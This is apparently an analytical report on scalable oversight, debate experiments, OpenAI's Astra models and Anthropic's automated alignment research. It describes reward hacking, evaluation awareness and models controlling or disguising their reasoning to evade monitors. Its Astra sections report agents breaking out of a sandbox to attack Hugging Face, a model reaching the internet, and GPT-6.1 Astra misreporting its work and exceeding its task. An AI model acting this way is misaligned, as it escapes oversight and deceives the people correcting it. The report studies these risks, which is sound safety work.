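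Burns and colleagues give two reasons why supervising superhuman models may be harder than their experiments were. Their models were trained on a great deal of text by people who could do the tasks well, but no such text exists for superhuman work. Future models will also be very good at predicting what people think, so they may copy their human supervisors' errors more easily than the models in the experiments copied a smaller model's.

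Later work has mostly clarified the limits. A theoretical analysis by Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, traces them to the supervisor's errors and to training the student too hard on the supervisor's labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites experiments in which adding more labels from a weak teacher eventually erased the student's gains, even when the student was much stronger than the teacher. Supervisors who don't know this could do harm by adding labels. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people spent a week on four of the most promising methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap between two small open models. Claude agents then did much better on the same test.

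### Debate and critique with newer models

An overseer can get help from the strong models. Debate does this, in the hope that exposing a false claim is easier than defending it. Early results were mixed, and debate worked best when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, so part of the benefit may have come from finding the right passage. It is harder to help a judge who can see everything and still can't solve the problem.

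*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this case with five pairs of models. The stronger model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem and then, in a separate role as critic, agreed or disagreed with it. The weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The paper compared this setup with consultancy, in which the judge hears only from the proposer.

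| Stronger model and judge | Problems the stronger model solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain from debate over consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (logic) | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (code) | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
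| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (code) | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The gains are in a score that weights recognising right and wrong solutions equally. Debate helped the two pairs with by far the widest gaps in problem-solving ability, so a wide gap doesn't by itself make a critic useless. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and judges checked much less once a critic had spoken.

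Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong solutions. This matters in training because approving bad work trains the model to produce more of it. The critic's first statement provided almost all of the gain, so developers may be able to save computing power by skipping the rebuttals. But five pairs is a small sample, and doing better than consultancy doesn't mean a judge is accurate enough to rely on.

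Debate may help human judges more than it helps weaker AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate unfamiliar questions in science and technology. They arranged for about half of the human judges to start with a mistaken view of the topic. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas consultancy made no significant difference. Results for weaker AI judges varied. In one comparison, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

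An accuracy of 57.6% is still poor when there are only two possible answers. Weighting and combining human judges' votes brought their accuracy to 65.3%, but no way of combining AI judges' votes produced a significant gain. When AI judges of the same kind discussed a case, judges in a correct minority switched to the wrong answer more often than judges in a mistaken minority switched to the right one. The pattern reversed in panels of different models. Mixed panels may therefore be safer, much as alignment methods protect better when they don't share weaknesses.

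The best recent evidence for debate comes from using it in training. In a Google DeepMind study, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using rewards from a weaker judge. Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. Its rewards kept rising while the share of problems it got right fell. This is a small-scale example of silent failure, because the judge's scores alone would have looked like progress. Kenton and colleagues could see the failure because they had an answer key.

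With a critic trained alongside the model, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. That peak was 74.7%, slightly above the 72.6% reached without a critic and below the 77.3% reached when the rewards came from the answer key. A weaker judge was easier to exploit, but adding a round of rebuttal brought the model's accuracy nearly back to its level with the stronger judge. So at least in this experiment, developers could make up for a wider gap between the judge and the model with more work.

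Training with debate carries a safety tax. It took more steps to reach peak accuracy, and giving the two roles separate models would double the memory needed. It also took some care to set up, because without a limit on the length of its criticisms, the critic learned to win with long ones. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will by default lead the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They describe a parallel study by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

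Debate may not be the best format for very weak judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares it with a procedure in which two models work through their disagreements step by step. For one pair of models, the procedure did 6.3% better than debate on average with the weakest judges but about 3% worse with stronger ones. The best method may therefore change with the capability gap between the judge and the models. The procedure may be risky if both models are misaligned, since they could agree on something false.

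### Have developers met the hard problems yet?

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thinks that current models are mostly well aligned, but that developers have hardly encountered the problems that could make alignment difficult. People can still understand what a model did and judge whether it was acceptable, though they sometimes need AI help because there is so much to read. The misaligned behaviour found so far has also been fairly easy to recognise, partly because models have written down their bad reasons. Hubinger worries most about training models to pursue goals in the world over long periods, which he thinks developers have done little of so far. If he is right, the success of today's methods is weak evidence that they will work on future models.

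In a reply to Hubinger, one reader argues that some of these problems won't get much harder, because each model is only slightly smarter than the last, so developers can use a model they trust to oversee its successor and learn from any failures. The reader also expects misaligned behaviour to stay recognisable, because models learn their possible characters from text written by people, none of whom were superintelligent.

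Hubinger agrees that this is the main hope. But he thinks AI progress is exponential, so the gap between one model and the next will keep growing. He adds that Anthropic still relies heavily on people to find alignment problems, and that a misaligned model unable to seize power itself could still do great harm just by sabotaging the research meant to align its successor.

Another participant, who worked on an index of AI capabilities, objects that whether progress looks exponential depends on the units. The length of the tasks that models can complete has grown exponentially, but Elo-style ratings have risen roughly in a straight line, so the gap between successive models has not been growing on those ratings.

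In the model of Engels and colleagues, oversight can become less reliable even if the capability gap between each system and its overseer stays constant. Suppose that each new system is 100 points above its overseer and that the first overseer succeeds 95% of the time. If an extra 100 points of capability helps the overseen system by 50 points more than it helps the overseer, the success rate will fall to 82% after five more generations and 52% after ten. If the overseer gains more instead, the success rate will rise with each generation. The overseer gained more in some of the four games and the overseen system gained more in others, so whether oversight becomes more or less reliable may depend on what developers are trying to oversee.

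Some researchers have become much more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he thinks current strategies will be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. They may be right, but Hubinger argues that we would expect good results so far whether or not the hard problems lie ahead.

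### Does checking stay easier than doing?

The reader who replied to Hubinger relies partly on an experiment in which people without expertise, helped by an AI, supervised a stronger model. Another participant doubts that the result will generalise, because the people and the AI had complementary skills, and people will have less to contribute once AI is better at everything. Similar doubts apply to training on weak labels. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) asks how a student that starts at 60% accuracy can learn from a 70% teacher and reach 75%, and looks for the answer in their complementary knowledge. A teacher with no knowledge to add could not help the student in this way.

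People might still be able to check work they couldn't have done. For example, following a proof is usually easier than finding one. But because the overseer is weaker than the system it is judging, checking the work has to be enough easier than doing it to make up for the difference in ability.

The experiments suggest that weaker overseers can judge stronger systems, but that this can't be taken for granted. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one in eight of the logic problems, but a critic still made it better at judging solutions to them. Judging was hard in the mathematics experiment because finding a mistake in the reasoning didn't settle whether the final answer was right, so the judge sometimes had to solve the problem itself. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for telling right answers from wrong ones, it learned to do so accurately, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded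 it for convincing the judge of the truth. The slow improvement matters because a critic that knows the right answer helps little if the judge can't tell that the answer is right.

Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models produced answers that were harder to criticise but also became better critics. Nobody has shown whether the difficulty of criticising answers or the ability to criticise them grows faster at the levels of capability that matter.

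Nearly all of these studies use questions with known answers, because otherwise researchers could not score the overseer. Kenton and colleagues warn that judges may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from persuasive ones when a task involves values or has no definite answer. Elasky and colleagues suggest that before relying on debate, developers should test whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge checks the claims it is given. A company could run that test on mathematics and code today. To apply the results to research plans that no person can evaluate, it would have to assume that its overseers do as well on those plans as on questions with known answers.

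## OpenAI's Astra models: weaker monitoring, training pauses and a withheld release

Companies already have to supervise models on work that has no answer key, and one of their main methods is to read what a model writes while it works. In 2026, OpenAI found that this method had become less reliable with its new Astra models. In the same few months, it paused training twice and withheld a model it had planned to release in October. Astra is therefore a useful case for studying whether harder alignment slows a leading developer, although much of the delay had other causes.

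### Why developers read a model's reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its working, known as its chain of thought, before it answers or acts. If it plans to cheat, the plan may appear in this text, where a second model can flag it. Actions alone can be hard to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the first Astra model, gives the example of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test or a piece of safety research. Someone who sees only the poor result can't tell whether the model could have done better.

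In mid-2025 Tomek Korbak and many co-authors warned that this method might not last. Several worked at OpenAI, and the group called the method valuable but "fragile", Gizmodo reports. A model doesn't have to write down everything that affects its answer. As models improve, they may need to write less, or may learn to change what they write when they know someone is reading. Developers can also make the written reasoning less reliable by rewarding reasoning that looks honest, a risk Karnofsky also saw in training on internal states.

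Karnofsky also worried that models would recognise tests and behave well only during them. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that recognition of tests, known as evaluation awareness, rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. Researchers usually measure it by counting how often a model's reasoning mentions that the situation may be a test, so a model that writes less can seem less aware than it is.

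### What OpenAI measured in Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI trained the model on more than 100,000 chips in its largest training run so far. Most of the points in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describe improvements over an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but one is that Astra is harder to monitor.

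To measure this, OpenAI had a second model, the monitor, answer questions about what Astra had done on various tasks. In some tests, the researchers added a hint to a problem, and the monitor had to determine whether the hint had affected Astra's answer. In others, it had to determine whether Astra had cheated on a programming task. The score is the share of cases with the behavior that the monitor catches, multiplied by the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

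Monitors that read the model's reasoning, either alone or with its actions, generally did worse on Astra than on Sol. A monitor that saw only the actions did better on Astra, partly because Astra's final answers more often mentioned the hints it had used. But on one test Astra scored better only because it was clumsier than Sol at hiding a violation.

Most of the loss came from Astra writing less reasoning. It left its reasoning empty or nearly empty more often, and the short reasoning it did write often lacked the evidence a monitor needs. When both models reasoned at length, the gap largely closed on three tests but remained on two others. In one of those two, which used health questions, added information shifted Astra's answers, but Astra justified them as if the information had played no part.

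OpenAI also measured how well its models can control their own reasoning when told to, for example by avoiding certain words. A low score is reassuring, because a model that can't control its reasoning on request probably can't disguise it. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. When told to think about anything except the question it had to answer, Astra described a sunlit desk and a mug in its reasoning, then answered correctly.

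That answer needed no written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found signs that the length of tasks Astra can complete without writing out its reasoning may have grown about tenfold. A monitor learns less from reading a model's written reasoning as the model becomes able to do more without it.

Astra could sometimes evade monitors in adversarial tests, where OpenAI told it to avoid detection. In some cases, it also tried to evade them only because it knew they were there. Monitors with access to Astra's actions caught far more than those with access only to its reasoning. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide useful reasoning inside unrelated text, so a harmful task that takes a lot of written reasoning should still be fairly visible.

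OpenAI doesn't yet know why Astra has so much control over its reasoning. The company is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning during training, and it doesn't attribute the control to the model's architecture. But the control grew during reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning is the cause, the problem will be hard to avoid, because companies rely on it to make reasoning models more capable.

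According to Fortune (2026), several outside safety experts also feared that other companies would copy Astra's architecture and extend it until nobody could follow their models' reasoning. Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times so that a model can do more computation before it writes anything. Daniel Kokotajlo told OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that others might take the design further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. Without one, a careful company that kept its models' reasoning readable might have to give up an efficient design that its rivals could use.

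OpenAI says that if future generations lose monitorability at a similar rate, it will probably soon have much less confidence that its current systems can detect many kinds of misaligned behaviour. It is investigating replacements, such as detectors that examine a model's internal activity, but is uncertain whether they will be enough. It also says it won't accept losses of monitorability beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations. This is close to step 3 of the argument that the lead shrinks, because an easy method is becoming less effective and the company must find another or wait.

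### Better behaviour in tests

OpenAI did not wait with Astra. It decided to release the model mainly because Astra had behaved much better than Sol in alignment tests.

| What the model did in the test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round an automated reviewer that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its assigned hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
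| Received a flag for serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work at OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Falsified data in a simulated research task run by Apollo | 36% | 0.17% |

The first two tests are fairly strong evidence, because OpenAI wrote them after it finished training Astra. The third imitates the conditions of a real attack by OpenAI's agents in July. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to target that test, although it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks.

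The simulated coding work is harder to interpret. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its own staff and had a monitor use each model's chain of thought to judge what it did next. Sol received 73 serious flags and Astra 34, but a model that revealed less in its reasoning would also receive fewer flags. If Astra had misbehaved as often as Sol, the monitor would have had to catch it less than half as often. That would be a very large drop, and several of the other tests measure actions directly, so Astra probably does behave better, though it is less certain by how much.

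In the simulated coding work, Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested more often than Sol's, in 9.6% of cases compared with 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every case in which either model showed awareness, Astra still received 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That is somewhat reassuring, but it can't rule out awareness that Astra never wrote down.

Apollo found much higher rates. Astra showed awareness in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same level of effort. Astra's rate rose to 50.6% when it reasoned for as long as it could. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence either that Astra was aligned or that it was misaligned.

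The UK institute's results were less favourable to Astra. The institute gave the model difficult hacking problems in a simulated setting where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to get malicious code accepted into them. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

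Astra often considered that the setting might be a simulation, and sometimes noticed actual flaws in it. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly believes are fake, these results reveal little about how it would treat real ones. But the institute points out that in earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of the real world as simulated before doing things they weren't allowed to do. Evaluation awareness can therefore make bad behaviour in tests as hard to interpret as good behaviour.

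### The Hugging Face attack and the August pause

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little help. Hundreds of them broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also hacked four other services, according to Fortune (2026). Astra took no part in the attack.

OpenAI had already seen the tendency behind it. In a July post, OpenAI described a new model that could pursue a goal through repeated attempts over a long period. Earlier models had stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, a closed environment for running untrusted software. This one often kept trying and sometimes looked for a way out. Persistence is a large part of what makes an agent useful, so a company can't simply remove it through training.

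OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools on its research computers. It then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it continue. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned run was still on hold.

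By then OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. On 7 August it had concluded that Astra might reach the Critical level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore had to guard against both theft of the model and harm the model might do to others, even before release. It had to stop any work that did not meet the new security standards.

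OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). If the hold began on 20 July, when OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, it lasted 39 days. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold after that.

OpenAI says the new security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The work also added automated checks, which now examine the internal activity, reasoning and actions of its strongest models whenever they use tools in training or tests. OpenAI estimates that these checks increase the computing power needed for the monitored work by roughly 20%. A company that had a fixed supply of chips and monitored everything would therefore get about 17% less work out of them (1/1.2 ≈ 0.83). Whether that delays the next model depends on how scarce chips are.

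The monitoring seems to help. OpenAI replayed the records of the July attack through the new system, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, this was more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The attack was blatant, and the engineers already knew what they were looking for, so the replay is weaker evidence that the system would catch subtle misbehaviour.

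### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, a model in training used a fault in the network settings to reach the live internet and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI's own monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI still paused training on its most capable models a few days later.

That pause was still in force on 29 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) was describing how the company trains frontier models on computers with no live internet connection, which suggests that at least some of the training had resumed. The pause therefore lasted for days at least, and probably less than two months.

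Meanwhile, OpenAI had been preparing to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the company expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help. On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release the model. This decision was separate from the training pause, which did not cover GPT-6.1 Astra.

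The model had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests of two kinds, honesty about its own work and staying within the task. It did not always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. It also continued without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

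Jain also said that GPT-6.1 Astra had overcome an earlier problem with laziness. The two changes are plausibly connected, since training that rewards a model for finishing more of its work may also reward it for ignoring obstacles or falsely claiming to have finished. If so, the safety tax here is either the usefulness OpenAI must give up or the extra time it needs to train a model that persists without overreaching.

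OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the decision a normal part of business, because the model would not have been good for users. The company hopes to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning and build later GPT-6 models from it, so it has lost only the last stage of training. In November OpenAI was still naming GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back.

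One failed model is limited evidence that alignment gets harder as models become more capable. GPT-6 Astra was more capable than Sol and behaved better in most tests, and GPT-6.1 Astra may just have had a bad training run. If another attempt on the same base model succeeds quickly, the failure will have delayed OpenAI by a few weeks or months. Repeated failures would support step 3 much more strongly. The case does show that alignment can get worse from one version to the next at a company working hard to improve it.

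### How much of the delay was due to alignment

OpenAI's delays had several causes, and only the withheld release was clearly about alignment alone.

| Delay | What prompted it | Main kind of problem |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | The Hugging Face attack | Containment, with some alignment work |
| Large run held until 28 August | The attack and Astra's hacking ability | Security and evidence of alignment |
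| Parts of Astra's development and release | Its possible Critical rating | Security against misuse and unauthorised actions |
| September training pause | A model reached the internet | Containment |
| GPT-6.1 Astra withheld | Deception and exceeding its task | Alignment |

The classification in the last column is approximate. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) calls the August slowdown perhaps the first public case of a frontier company slowing a model specifically because of concerns about hacking. Such concerns would exist even if every model were perfectly aligned, because criminals could use an obedient model for hacking. But OpenAI also used the time to strengthen alignment training and collect more evidence of aligned behaviour.

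Containment problems are partly alignment problems. The July agents needed a secure sandbox because they would leave an insecure one. A model that reliably kept to its task would have caused no harm through the faulty network settings in September. OpenAI says it relies heavily on sandboxes during training because it can't yet fully rely on alignment. Better alignment would therefore have made the same engineering mistakes much less harmful.

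The two kinds of delay may develop differently. OpenAI won't have to rebuild its research computers for every model, so much of that delay is the one-time kind that Christiano can accept, though OpenAI will have to keep testing the barriers against stronger models and keep paying for monitoring. An alignment failure like that of GPT-6.1 Astra could recur in any generation. If it does, such failures may affect the lead most over several years, even though they caused the smallest part of the 2026 delays.

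By contrast, OpenAI hasn't described any delay caused by lower monitorability. It released Astra even though monitoring worked less well than before, using more monitoring and relying on the model's better results in alignment tests. This is what the first section calls continuing with less assurance. The claim that weaker monitoring will lead to delays is still a prediction, based on OpenAI's statement that it won't accept losses of monitorability beyond some limit.

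The company's stated reasons may also be incomplete. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) mentions other possible motives for the summer's slowdowns, including a shortage of computing power and a wish to control spending before a stock market listing. He also takes seriously the possibility that the companies disliked what they saw in their models. The published incidents and test results make safety a credible reason, but outsiders can't tell how much the other motives contributed.

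### What it cost OpenAI

The delays can't be added together because they overlapped and affected different work. OpenAI continued smaller runs and preparations for Astra's release during at least part of the pause in its largest run. Its most advanced training probably lost two to six weeks in the summer and some more time in the autumn. Customers also went without GPT-6.1 Astra for at least the first half of November, even if OpenAI had planned to release it at the very end of October.

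OpenAI and its rivals kept releasing products in the same weeks. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon two days later. OpenAI launched the GPT-6 Sol and Luna models in the week before it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, and on 29 September it added a section to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra.

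By the end of September, OpenAI no longer seemed to be in the lead. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic had a clear edge among the most capable models. This is one commentator's opinion, formed a week after Opus 5.5 came out. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra can't have caused that edge, because Opus 5.5 came first. But OpenAI did give up its quickest chance to close the gap, since GPT-6.1 Astra was due within weeks.

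The earlier pauses may have contributed to Anthropic's lead, but only to the extent that they were longer than Anthropic's own delays. Anthropic delayed some of its training that summer, so OpenAI lost less ground than the length of its pauses suggests. Siegler noted in August that both companies had held models back without any formal agreement. Mowshowitz wanted Anthropic to go further and release no new top model until about the end of the year, unless OpenAI upgraded its models or someone else caught up. A delay like this by the leader would let a rival repair its models' alignment without falling further behind.

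### Safety cases before more training

On 29 September, the day after it withheld the model, OpenAI proposed a stricter standard for training frontier models, under which a developer would have to show through a safety case that a training run is safe enough before it continues. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators require safety cases in fields such as nuclear power.

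The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three parts of OpenAI's proposal. The first is alignment training, in which developers would clean their training data and penalise models that exploit flaws in their tasks, so that cheating is never rewarded. The second is containment, in which developers would use strong models to attack the sandboxes and then fix the weaknesses they find. The third is monitoring, with records that a model can't alter and alarms that can stop a run automatically. The proposal covers only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models by staff or customers.

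Two of the details directly address the problems with Astra. Automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought, so that training doesn't teach the model to disguise it. Developers should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds above which they would stop. A strict threshold could delay a model even if it had never misbehaved in a test. Astra showed this awareness in about half of Apollo's samples at the highest effort, so a threshold much below that level could delay similar models.

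A safety case also depends on the quality of its evidence. If models recognise more tests and reveal less in their reasoning, developers will have to do more work to reach the same confidence. They can at least test containment by attacking the sandbox. Showing that a model would behave well outside the sandbox is much harder, and better sandboxes don't help with that once customers have the model.

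OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Mowshowitz doubts the plan would be enough, but thinks fully carrying it out would be a huge improvement on current practice. By November, OpenAI had added safety cases to its own process and said its new requirements were slowing its releases.

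For now, that delay affects only OpenAI and any rival that chooses to copy it. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. If the body required all three to produce safety cases, they would all lose time, so the requirement would have less effect on which of them was ahead. It would not slow developers outside the body.

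## Anthropic's use of AI to do alignment research

A company that needs more evidence before each training run could have its existing models gather much of it. This is the main reply to the argument that the lead shrinks. If each safe generation of AI can work out how to align the next, the safety tax doesn't have to outgrow the lead, even if alignment keeps getting harder.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research but considers automating AI research, including alignment research, more urgent. Anthropic has published experiments in automating alignment research. In April 2026, its Claude agents beat two human researchers at training a strong model on a weaker model's labels. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested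 Claude on a wider range of problems.

### Ten failures with scores

Chen and colleagues chose ten failures that researchers already know how to measure:

- sycophancy
- giving in to jailbreaks
- obeying instructions hidden in data (prompt injection)
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking
- concealing uncertainty

The models to be fixed were small open ones with about 2 to 7 billion parameters.

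For each failure, four AI agents surveyed the literature. Five more, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each experiment, an agent picked a method, wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any results, and trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the model and posted the result where all five agents could build on it. The agents could not train the small model on answers from Claude or any larger model, and never saw the test questions.

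The score is the share of the safety gap that a method closes:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A method that raises a model from 40% to 70% closes half the gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five tests, and Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. With two tests, for example, a method that closed 80% of the gap on one and 20% on the other would score 40%. A method that made no progress on one of the tests would score zero. They also rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

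According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The best methods also helped on a test the agents did not know about and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods nearly always helped in Petri, an auditing tool that uses simulated conversations to try to bring out bad behaviour in a model. But when the agents worked on only one test per failure, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. The approach therefore needs several good measures of the same failure, and people had to choose and check those measures first.

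### The comparison with 28 human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas for seven of the failures from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea for one failure. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after the agents had searched for an average of 6.4 hours.

Anthropic does not treat its results as a direct comparison between the agents and human researchers, because the humans submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure and learned from each result. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also overstates how well the winning method works. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for the average human proposal, but the best human proposal came much closer to the best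 AI one. Researchers at the leading companies, with more time and better incentives, might also have done better than the study's participants.

A Claude agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and a human researcher cost $150. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the chips they used for training, or roughly as much as six and a half hours of one person's time. Even if a person's ideas are better on average, a company can afford to test far more of Claude's.

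Thirty runs in which the agents started from a human idea did about as well as thirty in which they chose their own direction. But the agents relied heavily on earlier human research. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one published technique, and in a single trial without the literature survey, the share of the gap they closed fell from 29% to 21%. Claude was mainly good at choosing among known methods and refining them.

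### A weaker Claude aligning a stronger one

A leader needs its current system to align a better one. Chen and colleagues tested this too, by having Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

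This is the kind of step Karnofsky hoped Magma could repeat, but it was very small. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability, and Opus 4.8 scores 158. The early version of Opus had also learned from some alignment-related data beforehand. Anthropic says that Sonnet's solution, which used just over 2,000 examples, was about 15,000 times more efficient than the company's own procedure. That figure is hard to interpret, because Sonnet was trying to correct ten failures on one audit, while a company has to make its model behave well in every other respect too.

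### Are these the failures that matter?

The study was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterized failures. That limit matters because nobody can measure the most dangerous failure in the argument that alignment gets harder, which is a system that behaves well until people can no longer stop it. Such a system would score well on all ten failures in the study.

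Some of the ten do resemble problems in much stronger models. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it was not always honest about its work and went beyond its instructions. OpenAI could measure both problems, so automated researchers might have shortened the delay. But Chen and colleagues did not test their methods after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, so their study can't show whether a fix would survive the rest of a frontier model's training. Pachocki warns that a model with good dispositions can learn to bend them if further training rewards it for achieving very hard goals. He thinks this probably happened in recent hacking incidents involving another company's model.

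Harder failures may also take longer to study. An agent can try hundreds of methods if each test takes 30 minutes, but some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days. Chen and colleagues therefore think alignment could keep improving but fall behind capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

### Capabilities research is speeding up too

Claude and its competitors also help build more capable models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later.

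Anthropic has since tried to measure the effect inside the company. In its index, the share of AI research and development that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models rated the work, so an error in how Claude judges it could affect the whole index. In September, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling in the speed of its development.

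These two findings are compatible. If Claude finished 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, development would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The true effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, since the work it leads still takes time and supervision. People still do much of the work at OpenAI too. Fortune (2026) reports that more than half of the tasks OpenAI's agents successfully completed in four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and that researchers delegated very little of their high-level planning.

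### How much faster safety research has to become

Help from AI protects the lead only if it speeds up safety research enough compared with capabilities research. How much is enough depends on how a company divides its effort. Let s be the share that goes to safety, and let r be the work needed to align a new generation of models divided by the work needed to build it. If AI makes safety research a times faster and capabilities research c times faster, alignment keeps pace when

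a/c ≥ r × (1 − s)/s

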